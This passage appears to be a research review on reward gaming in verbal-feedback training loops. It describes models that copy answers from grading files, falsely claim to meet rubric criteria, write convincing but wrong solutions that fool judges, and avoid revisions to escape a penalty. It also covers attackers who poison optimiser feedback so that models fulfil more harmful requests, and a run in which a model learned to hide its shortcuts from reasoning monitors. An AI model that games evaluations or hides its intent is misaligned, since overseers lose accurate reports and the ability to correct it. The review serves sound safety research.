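### Where reading the prompt isn't enough

Some prompts led to gaming without describing it. One told the model that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model copied answers from the script more often. Another only told the model to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which was enough to make it support delusions with pseudoscience. Such phrases often remained after the editing step removed the explicit rule. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice most of them, which seems fair for these examples.

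An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They reversed the score so that GEPA searched for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt included the length of the Nile and the facts that honey never spoils and dolphins sleep with one eye open. It still contained the task and the required answer format. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. Although the prompt is easy to read, probably nobody would predict its effect.

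Of the 56 multiple-choice prompts that produced little gaming, 30 openly told the model to game. Most of these told it to repeat an answer it had supposedly given earlier. The user's message told it not to rely on that answer, and the model often obeyed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's instruction in one test, the average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87. A prompt that looks ineffective could therefore start to cause gaming when users phrase their requests differently.

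A system can also game its reward when its prompt contains no instruction to do so. If a model already games before optimisation, the optimiser doesn't need to add the strategy to the prompt. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't need to discourage criticism. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so people who need the extra performance may still train the weights and lose the readable record that a prompt provides.

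### When somebody tampers with the feedback

In all the cases so far, an optimiser exploited an honest evaluator's mistakes or followed them. An outsider could also corrupt the feedback on purpose. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, measured this risk with GPT-4.1 as both the model and its optimiser. TextGrad rewrote the system prompt over 50 steps, using harmful requests as the training data. After each step, the researchers measured how many of a separate set of harmful requests the model fulfilled:

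| Feedback to the optimiser | Fulfilled at the start (%) | Highest share at any step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 7 | 5 |
| Correctness scores | 8 | 27 |
| Scores that secretly rewarded harm | 7 | 54 |
| Helpfulness scores, plus false feedback in the requests | 7 | 30 |
| Correctness scores, plus false feedback in the requests | 8 | 56 |

Harmful requests alone didn't corrupt the prompt when the score measured helpfulness, and the optimiser responded to the first batch by adding safety rules. With correctness scores, which put less weight on safety, the model became less safe as a side effect of the narrow goal, although nobody had tampered with the feedback. Scores that rewarded harm had the largest effect of any single change, even though the optimiser's instructions were still to pursue helpfulness. Another optimiser, Trace, gave nearly the same result.

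The measure takes the worst of 50 prompts, so it overstates the effect of a typical prompt. But chance can't explain much of the rise, because the same measure didn't increase with ordinary helpfulness scores. The experiment was also extreme because it used only harmful requests. When false feedback affected just 10% of the data, the highest share was 18%.

False feedback in the requests is more troubling for verbal loops, because the attacker needs no access to the evaluator. In best-of-n sampling or GRPO, a program sends the score directly to the selection or training step, so nothing a user writes can be mistaken for it. A prompt optimiser reads requests, answers and feedback together as text and has to tell them apart. When Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues marked the suspect text for the optimiser, the highest share fell from 30% to 15%, still about twice the starting level.

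## Does training on verbal feedback avoid gaming?

No experiment has yet shown that training on verbal feedback avoids gaming. Such training can improve a model as much as training on scores, and sometimes more, but most published methods still use a score or a verdict to choose what the model learns from. Luo and colleagues claim that their method avoids gaming, but their evidence is a poor test of that claim. The most encouraging result comes from an experiment that used written feedback to train the judge, but the model itself still learned from a numeric reward.

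### Imitating improved answers

Early methods turned feedback into examples to imitate. In a 2023 version by Scheurer and colleagues, as Song, Chen and colleagues describe it, the model writes an answer, receives a comment, and writes a revision y₁ with the comment in its prompt. Training then makes y₁ more likely as a response to the original request x, without the comment. The objective is to maximise

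$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_1)\,\log \pi(y_1 \mid x)\big]$$

where R is 1 if the revision counts as good and 0 otherwise. The comment shapes the revision, but R decides whether the model learns from it. If the pool critic did both jobs, the summary with invented figures would pass, and the model would learn to invent figures unprompted.

Later methods changed what the model imitates. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 method that trains models to write the critiques themselves. The method seems to need detailed critiques. When Luo and colleagues tried it with short, general comments on math answers, the model's average accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

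Imitation can also prepare a model to game a later stage of training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained models on science questions, using rewards from a language-model judge that applied a checklist. One model had first imitated answers that a teacher wrote to satisfy the checklist. During the reinforcement learning that followed, this model increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without providing the content. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for a model that had started with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher assesses the student's own outputs token by token. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses and gave no credit for such claims, the first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Both models were trained on numeric rewards in the final stage, so the first had probably picked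 up its habit of claiming compliance from the answers it imitated.

### Learning from every comment

Luo and colleagues train a model to reproduce an answer when the prompt contains the comment that answer received. After training, the model is given the praise an answer should earn and writes an answer to match. They call this model a feedback-conditional policy.

Their main experiment had two stages. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem. The researchers dropped problems whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, then picked one right and one wrong answer to each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano commented on both, and Qwen trained on the answers with their comments. In the second stage, Qwen wrote new answers with praise in its prompt, GPT-5-nano commented on them, and Qwen trained on each answer with the comment that answer had actually received.

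GPT-5-nano also gave each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the GRPO baseline trained on these scores. The comparison is unusually fair for this reason, since the words and the numbers came from the same evaluator, often in the same response. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning:

| Training | Mathematics (%) | General reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
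| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Verbal feedback, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Verbal feedback, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The verbal method's lead of 0.3 points over GRPO in mathematics is too small to matter. Two of the five tests are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and one more correct answer on either would raise the average by about 0.7 points. The result also depended on the training settings. Luo and colleagues report averages from 32.8% to 38.7% across seven configurations of the verbal method, and the 0.3-point lead comes from the best one. It is fair to conclude that verbal training can match GRPO here, which is impressive for a method with such a simple objective.

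The model learned what the comments meant. On one mathematics test, it solved 68.5% of the problems when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when the prompt contained a harsh review.

Luo and colleagues say their method doesn't need a verifier, and doesn't need feedback to be converted to scores or data to be filtered. But their experiment used correctness to choose the problems and answers for the first stage, and scores to decide which comments went into the pool of praise. GPT-5-nano also had the correct final answer when it wrote its comments, so a comment that called an answer correct carried the same information as an exact check.

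### Why lower scores don't show less gaming

Luo and colleagues base their claim to avoid reward hacking on GPT-5-nano's scores. In the second stage, the verbally trained model's scores fell behind the GRPO model's, although the two models were about equally accurate.

The claim follows only if GRPO's extra points don't reflect better solutions. That may be the case, since a model that had learned to write what GPT-5-nano scores highly would get a higher score at the same accuracy. But the score also covered rigour, completeness and clarity, which the benchmarks don't measure, so GRPO's solutions may have been better explained. Independent ratings of the solutions could show which explanation is right.

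The score is also the wrong proxy for the verbal method. Conditioning on praise maximises the chance of that praise, so a fair test would track how often the model's answers received the praise in its prompt, and whether they deserved it. A model could become very good at getting an undeserved "logically sound" without its overall score rising much.

In any case, this experiment left little room for gaming, because an evaluator that has the correct answer is hard to fool about whether a response is right. The claim would be stronger if the comments had come from an evaluator with a known blind spot, such as the pool critic, and the verbal method had still avoided gaming.

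### Praise for short answers

One part of the experiment does look like the start of gaming. When the prompts included comments from the pool that praised answers for being concise, the model's answers became shorter and shorter, and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which short answers earn approving comments and training on them produces still shorter answers.

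The earlier calculation about praise predicts this kind of drift. If short answers are twice as likely as long ones to be called concise, each ideal round of conditioning on that comment doubles the ratio of short to long answers. After five rounds the ratio is 32 times what it was, although nobody wanted answers that short. Readers want solutions with nothing superfluous, and the comment "concise" is only a proxy for that.

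Luo and colleagues report how length and training loss changed, but not accuracy, so we can't tell whether the answers got worse. They fixed the problem by removing comments about length from the pool, and answers then grew steadily longer, as they often do with GRPO. But someone first had to notice the problem and work out which praise was causing it.

### One model as student and teacher

Self-distillation uses a single model as both student and teacher. The teacher has extra text in its prompt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model behaves as though it had read the text. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback as the extra text, in a method called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO).

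The student first writes an answer y, and the environment returns feedback f, such as an error message. The software then adds f to the prompt and calculates how probable the model now finds each token of the existing answer. The teacher doesn't write anything new. For a possible token v at position t, the advantage is

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where y_{<t} is the answer up to that point. In one example, the request is for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this in the prompt, the model finds `+ 1` much less likely. If its probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, say, the advantage would be log(1/9), or −2.2, while the rest of the program would stay near zero. GRPO would have given every token in the program the same negative advantage.

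On recent competitive-programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Wholesale gaming is unlikely, because training used half of each problem's tests and the final measurement used all of them, so a program that passed only the tests used in training would have failed. A more sensitive check would compare how often each method's programs pass the training tests but fail the others.

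SDPO also uses verdicts. If any attempt at a problem passes its tests, the teacher's prompt presents that attempt as a correct solution. The prompt includes the error message only when no attempt passes. Hübotter and colleagues found that accuracy after 60 training steps was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone and 48.3% with both.

The error messages matter most before any attempt has passed. On nine very hard problems, Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time until it found a solution. Within 2,750 attempts it succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation with the same kind of feedback. GRPO would have learned nothing before the first success, since every attempt until then scored zero. These results show that verbal feedback can train a model even while every numeric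 reward is zero, at least if the feedback comes from running the program.

Feedback doesn't always help, though. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to code for graphics processors and got 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% without it. The results varied a lot between the three runs, but the version without feedback scored higher in each.

### The reward inside self-distillation

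SDPO has no separate reward model, yet it still turns words into a number. Take a single piece of feedback f and a teacher that doesn't change. Let π₀ be the original model and π_f the same model with f in its prompt. Bringing the student π close to π_f means reducing a KL divergence, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_f) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_f(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

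Minimising the left side is the same as maximising the reward log(π_f/π₀) with a penalty for moving away from the original model. An answer earns a high reward if the model assigns it a higher probability after reading the feedback than before. The equation is idealised, because in real training the feedback differs between attempts and the teacher changes along with the student. But it shows that the proxy is the model's own interpretation of the feedback, so a student that faithfully follows wrong feedback scores well.

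Suppose the pool critic outputs a request for the council's vote split. With that request in its prompt, the teacher would assign a higher probability to a specific vote count where the summary mentions the vote. Training would make such counts more likely in future summaries, without anyone scoring or selecting a draft. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not be able to learn from misleading feedback, but the equation suggests a worse possibility, that the model learns from it very well. They leave open-ended writing, where no program can check the result, for later work.

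*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) comes closer to such a setting. Its method uses self-distillation to learn from the messages real users send after receiving an answer. The method improved instruction-following and coped with irrelevant messages, but the researchers warn that follow-ups could reward evasive or misleading responses. For example, a user who thanks the model for a comforting falsehood would be rewarding a misleading response.

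### Revisions weighted by reward

Song, Chen and colleagues keep an explicit reward in both of their methods. In the first, the model revises its answer after reading a critique, then trains on the revision as if it had been a first attempt. The weight of a revision y₁ is

$$A = R(x,y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x,y_0^{\,i})$$

where the sum runs over N first attempts at the same problem. If one of four first attempts is right, their average reward is 0.25. A correct revision then gets a weight of 0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25, so the model also learns to avoid bad revisions. The older imitation method ignored them. In the second method, the model learns to predict the critique of its answer, alongside ordinary training on the reward.

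So each of these methods leaves a different job to the number:

| Method | What the words do | What the score or verdict does |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating revisions | Guide the revision | Decides which revisions to imitate |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Label each answer | Selects the first-stage data and the pool of praise |
| SDPO | Change the teacher's probabilities | Selects the solutions that the teacher sees |
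| Weighted revisions | Guide the revision | Sets the weight of each revision |
| Predicting critiques | Provide extra text to learn from | Supplies the main reward |

Verbal feedback clearly helped on tasks with an exact check. Llama 3.1 8B learned from critiques by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. On logic puzzles about who is lying, its first attempts were right 37% of the time after GRPO, 80% after training on weighted revisions and 88% after learning to predict critiques. Gains in mathematics were smaller. On one test, the scores were 52.6%, 54.8% and 56.7%, in the same order. When Song, Chen and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the weighted-revision method did worse. The gains on these tasks are improvements in J, because a program checked the answers.

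In creative writing, language models judged the results. The models trained on story prompts from a benchmark called LitBench. The researchers also tested them on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing and has a separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini. Scores run from 1 to 10:

| Method | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| GRPO | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| Rewriting text, weights unchanged | 8.25 | 5.30 |
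| Weighted revisions | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Predicting critiques | 8.40 | 6.39 |

Every method gained far more on LitBench, the task it was trained on, than on WritingBench. Weighted revisions gained 4.6 points on LitBench and 1.0 on WritingBench, while GRPO gained 2.6 and 0.2. The method that only rewrote text gained 4.1 points on LitBench but scored lower than before on WritingBench. Models that had learned to game the LitBench judge would produce this pattern, but so would models that had improved at writing stories and little else. Human ratings of the LitBench stories would help distinguish these explanations. The table isn't evidence that the verbal methods gamed either more or less than GRPO.

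### When the teacher knows the answer

The teacher's extra text can also give away the answer, and the student may then learn to act like a model that already has it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this problem in mathematics, where it is best documented. A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to search for it, so it assigns low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". Training then teaches the student to use these words less, even though the student still has to search and they often mark the point where it changes course.

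In one reviewed experiment, reasoning models lost up to 17% of their accuracy, in relative terms, after this kind of training, while models without long reasoning benefited from the same information. In another, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model produced familiar solutions more reliably but lost some of the rarer ones.

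If agreement with the teacher counts as the proxy, a student that agrees more while its accuracy falls meets the broad definition of gaming. I would still class most of these cases as bad feedback, because the student has copied a target that was wrong for anyone who lacks the solution, rather than found a weakness in an evaluator.

A cruder kind of leak occurs when the student learns to mention text it won't have when deployed. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, put privileged notes in the prompt to generate training examples. Without precautions, the model copied from the notes and referred to them freely, which made its outputs useless for training. Better prompts nearly eliminated these leaks. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) looked for leaks on TauBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that they did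 not increase during training. So this problem seems manageable.

Comments on mistakes may be safer than full solutions because they reveal less. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a pass-or-fail reward, the reference solution and a critique that followed the model's own steps. Accuracy with the critique was 5.3 points higher than with the reference solution and 16.1 points higher than with the reward. A teacher with the solution tended to change tokens throughout the answer, including correct ones, whereas a teacher with the critique changed only the steps that had failed. This advantage of verbal feedback depends on a critic that can find the right steps to criticise.

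### Written feedback for the judge

The best evidence that verbal feedback can make training harder to game comes from Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert who would be too expensive to consult on every draft. The simulated expert wrote detailed assessments of some stories and scored each one out of 100. Ye and Benton used these assessments and scores to train a cheaper judge, also based on Qwen3-8B, whose scores then guided GRPO. At intervals, the expert assessed new stories and Ye and Benton updated the judge.

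With an untrained judge, the expert's scores rose at first but fell within a few hundred steps, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern. Ye and Benton then trained judges on different parts of the expert's feedback. A judge trained only on the expert's scores was soon over-optimised, and the stories started to get worse by the expert's standard within 200 steps after every update. Judges trained on the written assessments were much harder to over-optimise and could go 500 to 800 steps between updates.

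A judge that learned from the written comments alone did as well as one that also received the expert's scores. Both judges started from 3,000 assessments, compared with 20,000 for the score-only judge, and led to about 80% of the improvement that training directly on the expert's scores had achieved.

This experiment comes close to the comparison that the essay studies lack. It used one expert, two forms of feedback and a separate measure of quality during optimisation. However, the score-only judge produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning before scoring, so some of the benefit may come from that reasoning. Each method also had only one or two runs. Since the expert was a language model, the experiment could not detect stories that fooled the expert too.

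The story-writing model learned only from a numeric reward and never saw the comments. The comments made that reward a better proxy. Verbal feedback may therefore do more to reduce gaming when it is used to train the evaluator than when it is shown to the generator.

### Self-play against a judge without answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies what happens when the judge has no expert to learn from. A Qwen3-4B model wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic problems, then judged them without access to the correct answers. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. For each problem, the preferred answer was one the judge had accepted. Zhou ran the whole process twice and repeated this with three random seeds. A separate program checked answers to 1,319 test problems against the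 correct solutions, but Zhou never gave these results to the model or the judge.

The judge accepted 71.6% of the answers before training and 93.8% afterwards. Actual accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between the two depends on the judge's two kinds of error:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,u - a\,m$$

where a is accuracy, u is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m is the share of right answers that it rejects. Training raised u from 65% to 91%. Before training, about 28% of the accepted answers were correct, so acceptance at least told a user something. Afterwards the figure was about 21%, hardly better than picking an answer at random.

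A control experiment suggests that the judge was the cause. When Zhou kept the same training algorithm but rewarded answers that matched the correct solution, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap barely changed. The new mistakes also weren't specific to one judge, since Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57% of the wrong answers after training, up from 48%, and Gemma 3 12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. The model had learned to write tidy solutions with bad arithmetic. It wasn't padding them, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted had become shorter on average.

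The headline figures come from a deliberately difficult setting, in which Zhou told the model to answer without reasoning at length. This kept its accuracy near 20% on problems it could mostly solve otherwise. The low accuracy matters because, by the formula, the gap can never exceed 1 − a. When the models could reason, their accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Chance also matters, since three of five runs showed the effect with Gemma 3 12B as both author and judge.

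This was not training on verbal feedback, because the model received the judge's verdict only as a choice between an accepted and a rejected answer, with no written critique. The result therefore can't show whether written feedback would have reduced or worsened the gaming. But the weakness Zhou identifies is in how the judge reaches its verdict, because a judge that reads a plausible answer tends to agree with it. The same judge could just as easily write that the arithmetic is sound. A feedback-conditional policy would then learn to produce answers that get that comment, and a self-teacher would have no criticism to learn from.

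Changing the order of the judge's work helped far more than changing its instructions. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject it if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only matching answers. Training on those verdicts produced no false acceptances among about 380 wrong answers.

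The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem itself. On programming tasks, it made a small judge slightly worse because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. It also requires a definite answer to compare, as in arithmetic problems, so it doesn't suit essays or summaries.

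## What reduces gaming in verbal feedback loops?

Gaming falls most when the evaluator has evidence that doesn't depend on the generator's draft, such as the result of running a program or an answer the judge worked out itself. Telling a model not to game, or a judge to be careful, helps much less. Models can also repair a faulty rubric, although the flaws tested were easy to spot. Limits on optimisation reduce the damage but don't correct the evaluator, and in one experiment the model gamed the remedy too.

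### Checking the work against something else

The simplest fix for the pool critic is to give it the article, since Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak's evaluators were much more accurate when they had the source text. For code, the equivalent is to run the program.

In Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them by reading the code without running it. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed hidden tests. When the judge chose the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

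Tools can also ground written feedback. In *ReLook*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write web pages. Software took screenshots of each page in a browser, and a critic that can read images used them to write comments and give a score. A page that failed to display got a reward of zero, however good its code looked to the critic. Adding this rule raised the quality of Qwen2.5-7B's pages from 24.9 to 25.8 out of 100, as scored by a model other than the critic. The improvement is small, and the experiment didn't measure gaming directly.

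Tests are proxies too, and they cover less of a task as it gets larger. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden test results grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's arithmetic judge became much harder to fool once it had to write its own answer before using the one it was judging. A simple bound explains why. If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only a match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. So

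$$u \le 1 - s$$

where u is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and s is its own accuracy on those problems. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. When merely told to recompute the solution, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, so it can't have been working independently. A judge in a fresh context, which helped in the essay experiment, would still have this problem, because the influence comes from the answer itself.

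The procedure also worked for Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted only 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to answer first. The Qwen judge accepted 97% of correct answers when it solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, so the procedure didn't make it too strict.

Adding more judges of the ordinary kind was far less effective. Zhou tried accepting an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all agreed. Before training, all three accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with about 24% if their mistakes had been independent. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy all three, the share of its wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that was not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

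The benefit of answering first depends on the judge's ability. In the programming experiment, it reduced an 8B judge's gap from 38 points to 23 but increased the 1.7B judge's from 59 to 64.

The order of the judge's reasons and score also mattered in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, where a judge rated the quality of code in 54 directories. Its ratings matched the reference scores exactly 46.3% of the time. After four attempts to improve its prompt, with tighter definitions and rules for particular defects, the figure was 42.6%. It rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. A judge that scores first may just write reasons to support that score. However, a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the directories, and the test didn't show whether the new judge was harder to game.

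A summary has no single answer to match, but before reading the draft, a critic could still list the facts a summary needs, so that the draft can't influence the list. Zhou leaves such methods for open-ended work to future research.

### Repairing the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward bad work if the rubric is wrong. *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025) has the model fix the rubric. The model answers the task under the flawed rubric, then criticises its answer by that rubric. With all of this in its context, it rewrites the rubric, then answers the task again using only the new version.

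The main experiment used writing tasks, such as a film review in very ornate prose. Gallego added a piece of code to each rubric that gave the maximum score to any text containing a particular word, such as "exorbitant". An answer counted as gaming if it contained the word. Each model did 48 tasks, and a separate test simply told the models not to game:

| Model | First answer (%) | Told not to game (%) | After repairing the rubric (%) |
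|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 67 | 62 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 71 | 46 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 19 | 8 |
| Mistral Small | 57 | 50 | 0 |

The average fell from 59% to 3% with the repair, but only to 42% with the instruction. Pan and colleagues likewise found that better prompts did not solve the problem in their feedback loops. The quality of the answers didn't drop. A separate judge scored them by the original rubric, without the added code. The share scoring above 99 out of 100, the measure described in Gallego's code notes, rose for four models and stayed level for the fifth.

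In a second experiment, the instructions for two coding agents included a note that an internal benchmark rewarded a pointless habit, such as ending every text with a question. One agent gamed five of eight tasks, and the other gamed six. With rewritten instructions, neither agent gamed any of the tasks.

These results probably overstate how well models recognise a bad rubric. The first prompt told the model to maximise its score under the rubric, so the model was partly following instructions when it used the special word. The added code was also marked as internal and not for release, so a model writing a rubric for other models to use had a reason to leave the code out even if it saw nothing wrong with it. Gallego also didn't test a version in which the model rewrote the rubric without first answering and criticising, so we can't tell whether those steps helped.

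A model is most likely to recognise a flaw that conflicts with something else it can see. A magic word, for example, has nothing to do with the photography in a film. In one coding example, the agent noted in its criticism that it had added two exclamation marks the user hadn't asked for. The pool critic's preference for detail is much harder to recognise as a flaw, because detailed summaries often are better. A generator with the article in its context might notice that its vote count was invented and add a rule that every figure must come from the article. But the critic couldn't enforce that rule without the article. Biddulph and Carroll's editor had similar trouble with harmless-looking rules in prompts when it didn't know the loophole. Gallego acknowledges that real flaws may be subtler than planted ones.

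Letting a model rewrite its own criteria is also risky. Gallego's procedure doesn't check that the new rubric is better, so the model could remove a sound but inconvenient requirement. In Wahi's field report, an optimiser deleted correct tax rules from a prompt because the labels were wrong.

### Limiting rounds and holding back tests

If the evaluator's faults remain, people can limit how hard the loop optimises against it, most simply by capping the number of rounds. In the web-page experiments by Li and colleagues, an untrained model's pages started to get worse after two or three rounds of revision, even with feedback. They capped revision at three rounds, though mainly for efficiency.

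Capping the number of rounds doesn't help when the damage happens in the first round, as it did with the pool summary. Choosing the right cap also requires a separate measure of quality, because the evaluator's score can keep rising after true quality has peaked.

Held-out tests can provide that measure, but new inputs aren't enough if the same judge scores them. A second judge helps only to the extent that its weaknesses differ from the first judge's, and Zhou's larger Qwen judge shows that they may not.

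### Fixed checks that outrank the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a prompt optimiser whose language-model reviewer can't overrule a set of fixed checks. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit, and the reviewer assesses it. Only a separate coordinating agent can apply the edit, and only after the edit has passed both the fixed checks and the review.

| Safeguard | How it works | What can still get through |
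|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks on the text | Reject edits that make too many changes, break the output format or tell the system to use forbidden tools | Harmful wording that the checks don't cover |
| Retest and rollback | Restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls | Edits that raise the pass rate by exploiting the judge |
| Held-out cases | The models that write and review edits never see them | Exploits that also work on new cases |
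| An impossible test case | A perfect score triggers an audit | Cheating that deliberately fails this case |
| A limit of three retries | Reduces the chance to learn what the reviewer accepts | Edits tailored to the reviewer within three tries |

The impossible case began as an accident, when someone wrote a test whose expected answer treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal contract violation. No honest analysis would reach that conclusion, but agents with file access passed all 47 cases in the test suite, including this one, because they had found saved results containing the expected answers. Without file access, the score was 68.1%. Tools that let an agent check its work can therefore also let it find the answers. The remedy was to remove file access and watch for perfect scores.

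The system recorded 13 rejections or rollbacks in about 50 rounds of editing. Six were the harmful edits that the reviewer had approved, and three contained instructions to use forbidden tools. Two broke a limit on examples that differed from the one in the optimiser's instructions. The last two were the impossible-case incident and the empty judge prompt, which the field report elsewhere says a human audit caught. Few of these clearly show the fixed checks preventing gaming, and there was no comparison without the checks.

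On the largest suite, an optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which is good evidence against memorisation. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases.

The main weakness is that the retest still depends heavily on a language-model judge, and fixed checks can override the judge only on matters that someone has written a check for. The edit that filled explanations with keywords that the judge scored highly followed every formatting rule and raised the pass rate, so it would probably have passed the fixed checks and the retest, and raised the held-out score too.

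### How a model gamed a penalty for bad revisions

The *ReLook* experiments show that a remedy for bad revisions can itself be gamed. Revisions sometimes made pages worse despite useful comments, so Li and colleagues first tried a negative reward for any revision that scored lower than the previous draft. The model then revised less often, since this avoided the penalty.

A penalty for failed revisions is meant to produce better revisions, but a model can also avoid it by not revising at all. Suppose a revision has a 60% chance of raising the score by 5 points and a 40% chance of lowering it by 5. On average, revising gains 1 point. If a penalty takes away another 5 points for each failed revision, revising loses 1 point on average, and the model scores higher by stopping after its first draft.

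Li and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept a revision in the training record only if it scored higher than every earlier draft. Otherwise the model tried again, up to ten times, before the loop stopped with the best draft so far. Training no longer discouraged revision, and the model revised more often as it went on. The acceptance rule raised the separate evaluator's score from 25.8 to 27.9.

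But the new rule can still accept a revision because of a lucky score, a form of the winner's curse. Suppose revisions never changed the quality of a page and the critic's scores varied at random. By symmetry, the first draft would have the highest of eleven scores only one time in eleven, so at least one of the ten retries would count as an improvement about 91% of the time. The separate evaluator's result suggests that many of the improvements in the actual experiment were genuine. People also preferred the fully trained model's pages on 50 of 100 tasks and the original model's on 20, with 30 ties, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the acceptance rule. Scoring each revision a second time before accepting it would filter out some of the lucky scores, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

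### Does written reasoning reveal gaming?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can search that text for signs of gaming. The search is less useful if training also penalises those signs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

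Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to the frequency of terms related to gaming. Over the same period, signs of gaming in the solutions rose by 26%. If that means 26% more shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often these terms appeared would have seen a large improvement while gaming was becoming more common.

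In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the amount of gaming-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning gaming in the main run, although that run was small and was not part of any production model. The result also fits an earlier OpenAI paper, which, according to thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, found that models under enough training pressure learn to write reasoning that hides their intent.

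A model's reasoning is therefore most informative when nothing rewards or penalises the model for what it writes there. Even then, the reasoning can leave out many shortcuts. At the start of Google's run, 11.2% of the shortcuts already went unmentioned, and the trained models in Biddulph and Carroll's word-chain task hardly ever mentioned theirs.

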